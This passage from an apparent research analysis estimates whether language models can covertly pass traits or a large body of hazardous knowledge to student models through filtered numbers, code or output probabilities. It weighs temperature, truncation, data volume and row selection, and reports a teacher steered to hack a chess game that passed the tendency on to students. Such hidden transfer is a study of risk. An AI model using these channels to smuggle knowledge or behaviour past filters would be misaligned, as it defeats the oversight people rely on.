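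That conclusion now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned student acquired the cat preference when it had 500,000 rows. Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, though this needed a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. LoRA seems to reduce the number of rows a student needs, but it isn't required.

The weak results at low ranks seem to come from using one learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank, low-rank students learn the cat preference from 10,000 rows, while students with rank 256 or full fine-tuning learn nothing measurable at any learning rate. With 250,000 rows, students at every LoRA rank learn the owl and dog preferences. Fully fine-tuned students approach the same level only as the dataset grows towards a million rows.

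New rows help more than extra passes over the same rows. A student trained for two passes over 25,800 rows (51,600 training examples) ends up with a stronger cat preference than one trained for forty passes over 10,000 rows (400,000 examples). This holds at every rank tested, and the lead grows with the rank. Dong and colleagues found the same advantage for distinct rows with the total fixed at 60,000 training examples, but the gain levelled off as the number of distinct rows grew. This could mean that the student had extracted most of what it could, or that 60,000 examples were too few to use the extra variety.

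Repeating a dataset helps so little because the sampled tokens are noisy, and the student trains on the same chance errors each time. Nief and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the random seed for generating the data affected transfer much more than the seed for training the student.

Changing the training objective doesn't remove the need for new rows either. Direct preference optimization trains the student to prefer one answer over another, in this case the teacher's numbers over the base model's numbers for the same prompt. Students at every rank stay near the baseline with about 26,000 such pairs, but all of them pick up the teacher's preference with 250,000.

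Some apparent thresholds result from how the test samples answers. In one fully fine-tuned student with 500,000 rows, the rate of "cat" answers stayed near zero for the first thousand training steps and then rose sharply. The probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but the test drew answers only from the most likely tokens, so "cat" could not appear until it was among them. A student that fails the test after training on 10,000 rows may therefore still have become slightly more likely to answer "cat".

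In all these experiments, the extra rows conveyed only the same short message. A hundred times as much data allowed a less suitable training method to convey a preference that low-rank LoRA can convey with 10,000 rows. These results fall well short of showing that the same increase in data could convey a message a hundred times as long.

### How many rows 200,000 bits would take

The capacity formula for steering vectors gives a rough estimate for the hypothetical handbook of 200,000 bits. We make three generous assumptions:

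- The teacher's numbers diverge from the base model's as much as the cat prompt's did, by 0.141 nats per token, with 40 tokens per row.
- All of this divergence concerns the contents of the handbook.
- The divergence spreads evenly over K visible directions.

Each row then adds 2 × 40 × 0.141, or about 11.3, to the sum of the signal-to-noise ratios. With N rows, the data can convey

I = (K/2) · log2(1 + 11.3 · N/K)

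Setting I to 200,000 and solving for N gives

N = (K/11.3) · (2^(400,000/K) − 1)

| Visible directions | Bits per direction | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 56 | about 10^36 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 1.9 billion |
| 40,000 | 5 | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 2 | 130,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 28,000 |
| 20 million | 0.01 | 25,000 |

Whether more data could close the gap depends almost entirely on the number of visible directions. If a single steering vector has to carry the whole handbook, no amount of data would be enough. With 20 million directions, as in a rank-8 LoRA for Qwen, 25,000 rows would be enough in principle, which is fewer than the cat experiment used.

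The last two entries are unrealistic, because each direction would hold much more noise than signal. A receiver can recover a message through that much noise only if the sender has encoded it with enough redundancy to correct the errors. Nobody encodes incidental leakage, so each direction would have to be readable by itself, as it roughly is at 2 bits per direction. The 100,000 directions needed at that rate also agree with how models store facts, since the handbook would occupy about 100,000 of the teacher's parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Those parameters would still have to affect the numbers, and no one has measured whether they do.

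The second assumption is probably the weakest. Much of the cat prompt's divergence seems to have nothing to do with cats, and knowledge that isn't needed to continue a list of numbers may affect the digits far less. The number of rows needed is inversely proportional to the relevant divergence, so if only a thousandth of the divergence concerned the handbook, the estimate for 100,000 directions would rise from 130,000 rows to 130 million.

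Actual students do much worse than the formula. Dong and colleagues' 40,000 rows conveyed at least 3 bits about the teacher's favourite animal, or about one bit per 13,000 rows. At that rate, 200,000 bits would take 2.7 billion rows, or about 107 billion tokens. The French rule took 4.5 million rows for 16 bits, which extrapolates to 56 billion rows, or more than 2 trillion tokens. Large developers train on datasets of this size, so the volume alone doesn't rule out such a transfer. But extrapolating linearly from 3 bits to 200,000 is unreliable, and the formula suggests that each additional row would add less than the one before.

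### Sampling temperature

Someone who can't afford more rows might try to put more signal into each by changing the sampling temperature T, which divides the logits. Consider a position where only two tokens are plausible. In the base model, the first token's logit exceeds the second's by g, and in the teacher by g + e, where e is a small shift that the trait causes. At temperature T, the base model picks the first token with probability

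p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where the e in this one expression is the base of natural logarithms. The shift changes this probability by about p(1 − p)e/T. For two nearby probabilities, the KL divergence in nats is about the squared difference divided by 2p(1 − p). Combining the two gives

D ≈ p(1 − p) · e² / (2T²)

| Logit gap g | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 e² | 0.125 e² | 0.031 e² |
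| 4 | 0.0007 e² | 0.0088 e² | 0.013 e² |

A low temperature magnifies the shift when the two tokens are tied, but when the first token is far ahead, it makes both models produce that token nearly every time, so the shift is hard to detect. A higher temperature makes the second token appear more often. For a gap of g logits, the formula is largest at a temperature of about g/2.4, so a temperature of 1 is ideal only for positions with a gap of about 2.4 logits.

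The best temperature for a dataset therefore depends on how often the model is undecided. If half the positions are ties and the other half have a gap of 4, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 11 times as much signal as a temperature of 2. If only one position in a hundred is a tie and the rest have a gap of 4, a temperature of 2 gives more than twice as much signal as a temperature of 0.5. At very high temperatures, every token becomes about equally likely and the signal vanishes in both cases.

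This calculation compares a teacher with a base model sampled at the same temperature. A student normally trains at temperature 1, so if the teacher was sampled at a different temperature, the student also has to learn that the teacher's numbers are more or less predictable than its own. That adjustment is the same for every teacher and carries no information about the trait. A high temperature also produces more answers in the wrong format, which the filter discards.

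#### Greedy decoding

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, and the formula no longer applies. A shift affects the output only if it changes which token is most likely. The teacher then picks a token that the base model would never pick after the same text.

Sampling at temperature 0 can make small shifts easier to detect. Suppose the gaps range evenly from −5 to 5, and the teacher raises each one by 0.1. The top choice then changes at the 1% of positions where the gap was between −0.1 and 0. An analyst with a copy of the base model would typically find such a change within about a hundred tokens. At temperature 1, the average divergence at these positions is 0.0005 nats, so a hundred tokens would provide only 0.07 bits of evidence.

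Greedy decoding can produce only one row per prompt, so Nief and colleagues' pool of 640,000 prompts would yield at most 640,000 rows, while random sampling can keep producing new ones. Greedy rows also don't guarantee fast learning, since Dong and colleagues used them and still needed tens of thousands of rows.

#### What happens in practice

Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature for two animals. The cat preference transferred best with greedy decoding, and the eagle preference with higher temperatures. They suggest that the cat teacher assigns high probability to the digits that distinguish it from the base model, so greedy decoding produces those digits every time. If a teacher divides its probability among several digits, only random sampling reveals this. They didn't report these probabilities, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, but like the derivation, it implies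 that no temperature is best for every trait.

Raising the temperature can't close the gap. Even with perfectly random digits, a row of ten three-digit numbers holds at most 100 bits, about 12 times the 8 bits that the cat prompt's divergence allows. A 200,000-bit handbook is 50,000 times the size of a 4-bit preference.

### Truncation, random seeds and row selection

Many systems truncate the list of possible tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches p. In the two-token example with a gap of 4, the first token has 98% probability at temperature 1. Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps only that token, so the result at that position is the same as with greedy decoding.

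Truncation usually hides small shifts, but it can make a few easier to detect. If the trait lifts a token just above the cutoff, the teacher will sometimes write a token that the truncated base model cannot produce. The net effect on transfer is unclear. Chen and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues (in their number experiments) and Zhao and Zhong all sampled without truncation, so their results don't measure it.

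The random seed matters too, because it determines the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. In one public dataset of numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model, all roughly 30,000 requests started from the same seed. The first number in each response had an entropy of 6.7 bits, compared with 9.6 bits in freshly generated data. These entropies correspond to choosing from about 100 and nearly 800 equally likely values, respectively.

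A shared seed doesn't necessarily reduce the signal. An analyst who knew the seed could run the base model with the same random numbers and see exactly which tokens the trait had changed. A student can't make that comparison and relies on chance errors averaging out over many rows, which happens less well when every row begins with the same draw. The experiments with 10,000 and 25,800 rows used the shared-seed dataset while the larger ones used fresh data, so some of the benefit of the larger datasets may come from their greater variety.

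Selecting rows can make each one more informative. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, kept only the half of the rows most typical of the French teacher. We can estimate the effect by assuming that a row's log-likelihood advantage under the teacher follows a bell curve. When this advantage is the sum of many small shifts, its variance is about twice its mean.

| Average evidence per row before selection | In the selected half | Change per row | Change in the total |
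|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 nats (cat prompt) | 8.3 nats | 1.5 times | 0.7 times |
| 0.028 nats (the assumed 0.001 bits per token) | 0.22 nats | 8 times | 4 times |

Selecting half the rows raises the total evidence when the signal is weak, but when the signal is strong, more evidence is lost with the discarded rows than is gained in the ones kept. The total can rise because whoever selects the rows uses the teacher to score them, which adds information. Dubiński and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on unselected rows, so the actual benefit of selection is unknown.

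Selection can work even without a teacher to write the data. Blank and colleagues describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks a subset of existing training data so that a student trained on it acquires a bias absent from the full dataset. But keeping one of every two candidate rows adds at most one bit per candidate, and a student that only learns to predict the rows will not decode an arbitrary message hidden in the choice of rows.

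### Releasing probabilities instead of samples

Probabilities can carry far more information than sampled tokens. For the French rule, students received probabilities for 29 tokens at each position, which take up 464 bits at 16 bits each. A single token drawn from 29 carries at most 4.9 bits. Repeated sampling could in theory provide the same information, but estimating a probability of one half to within about 0.001 takes around 250,000 draws from the same position.

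This extra precision reduces the number of texts a student needs. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on a teacher's probabilities for continuations of ordinary web text. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Repetition works better here than with sampled tokens because the targets contain no sampling noise for the student to memorize.

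But targets that carry more information can transfer less. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, students picked up a preference for bears more strongly than with the whole vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and most strongly with the top 5 to 30. The full list contains everything in the shortened one, so the improvement must come from how the student learns. They excluded students trained on only the single most likely token because those students had become too poor at predicting ordinary text.

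Probabilities can also transfer a more complex trait than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board position. Three students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 rows of numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

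The teacher's hacks can involve many steps, but its data probably passed on little information. The unmodified model already hacked in about one game in nine, so it had the necessary skills. The increase in the hacking rate from 10.9% to 58.3% corresponds to 2.4 bits, by the same measure that gives 5.9 bits for the owl preference.

Probabilities improve transfer the most, but they haven't removed the difference between short and long messages. After 20 passes over hundreds of thousands of rows, the best student of the random network still explained only 38% of the variation in that network's outputs. If a developer publishes only text, nobody can reconstruct the probabilities from it without the teacher.

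### Code and ordinary answers

Numbers are a narrow channel because continuing a list uses only a small part of what a model can do. Code and prose have more tokens per row and vary in more ways, so they might make more directions visible. We can compare the carriers by entropy, number of visible directions and measured transfer, though the evidence for each is limited.

Code is often predictable, because the syntax and earlier lines determine much of what follows. A code completion of 200 tokens at 0.3 bits each would hold 60 bits of raw entropy, compared with about 34 bits for a row of numbers from the cat teacher. An ordinary answer of 100 tokens at 1 bit each would hold 100 bits. These lengths and rates are assumptions, but they suggest that the carriers differ by a small factor rather than by orders of magnitude. Raw entropy is also a poor measure of how much signal each one holds.

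Blank and colleagues tested whether code could pass a preference for cats from a Qwen teacher to a student. They removed every sample that contained the word "cat" and had another language model look for subtler references, but the student still acquired the preference. As with numbers, steering the base model with a single vector largely reproduced the preference, and removing that vector suppressed most of it. They found the same for a preference for tigers that passed to Llama through paraphrases of ordinary text.

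These experiments don't show that code carries more information. If one vector explains most of what the student learned, the code conveyed at most a few thousand directions. A preference for cats takes only a few bits to specify. Blank and colleagues chose numbers for their main experiments because Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest effect with numbers.

Zhao and Zhong compared how traits transferred through several carriers, including two-digit numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code. Related traits gained together in every setting. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, numbers and random tokens produced similar patterns of gains between groups of traits, with correlations of 0.76 for cities, 0.96 for animals and 0.77 for colours.

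If different carriers convey the same coarse information, combining them would only repeat it. But this evidence covers only preferences within three categories, and two carriers could still differ in the finer details. It also doesn't show which carrier is more efficient, because the code students made one pass over 5,000 rows, while the students of the other carriers generally made three passes over 10,000.

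Skills have transferred best through ordinary answers. Dubiński and colleagues' student got better at counting letters after training on 11,000 such answers, and Dong and colleagues needed about a tenth as many rows to convey preferences through worked solutions as through numbers. One reason may be that prose engages more of the model. Prose can also contain hints that a filter misses, so some of the extra transfer may not be subliminal.

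For hazardous procedures, the second possibility is more serious. A teacher that knows the procedures can state them openly in ordinary answers, and the whole handbook then takes about 100,000 tokens instead of billions. Text closer to the subject conveys more, but a reader or filter can also recognize it more easily. Restricting the teacher to numbers avoids that problem by excluding nearly everything it could say.

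### Combining the favourable choices

The strongest argument that the gap could close assumes that a developer trains a student on an unfiltered teacher's probabilities, using many varied prompts, and that the two models share a base. The targets then have ample room for 200,000 bits and lack the sampling noise that hampers other students. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment with a small network, a student recovered 35,000 labels it had never seen, or about 230,000 bits. If a language model's stored facts affected its probabilities on ordinary text as strongly, a student might acquire a comparable amount.

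More data could also help. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial distillation datasets are probably much larger and more diverse than theirs, which might strengthen transfer, although they didn't test this. With the French rule, the sampled-token student gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million examples, so early failures may not be final.

One reason to doubt that these changes would close the gap is that the small network's student trained on the same kind of inputs as the hidden labels and had the same architecture as its teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 students also trained on the right kind of inputs, but they recovered only part of their labels. In the experiments with language models and unrelated text, the largest new message is the random network, and the best student may have received a few hundred bits of it. All the stronger results involve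 something the student could already do.

A filtered student would also lack the advantage of a shared base and may have no internal representation of the facts. Changing the temperature or adding rows can strengthen a signal in the numbers, but neither gives the student a way to interpret it. If the weights that store the procedures don't affect the carrier data, the data contains no signal to strengthen.

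For sampled numbers and code, we find the case against closing the gap much more convincing. Temperature, truncation and row selection change the signal by modest factors, and more rows help only if the relevant divergence is large enough and the student can use it. Training a student on the probabilities of a teacher with the same base model is harder to rule out, because nobody has tested it with a large body of new facts and unrelated text.

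Researchers could narrow the question without training any students. They could fine-tune two copies of a model on invented biographies that differ only in their facts, then compare the copies' probabilities on number prompts to measure the divergence d that those facts cause. Whatever the student or training method, a billion 40-token rows of sampled numbers could convey 200,000 bits only if d were at least 0.000005 bits per token, one forty-thousandth of the cat prompt's divergence.
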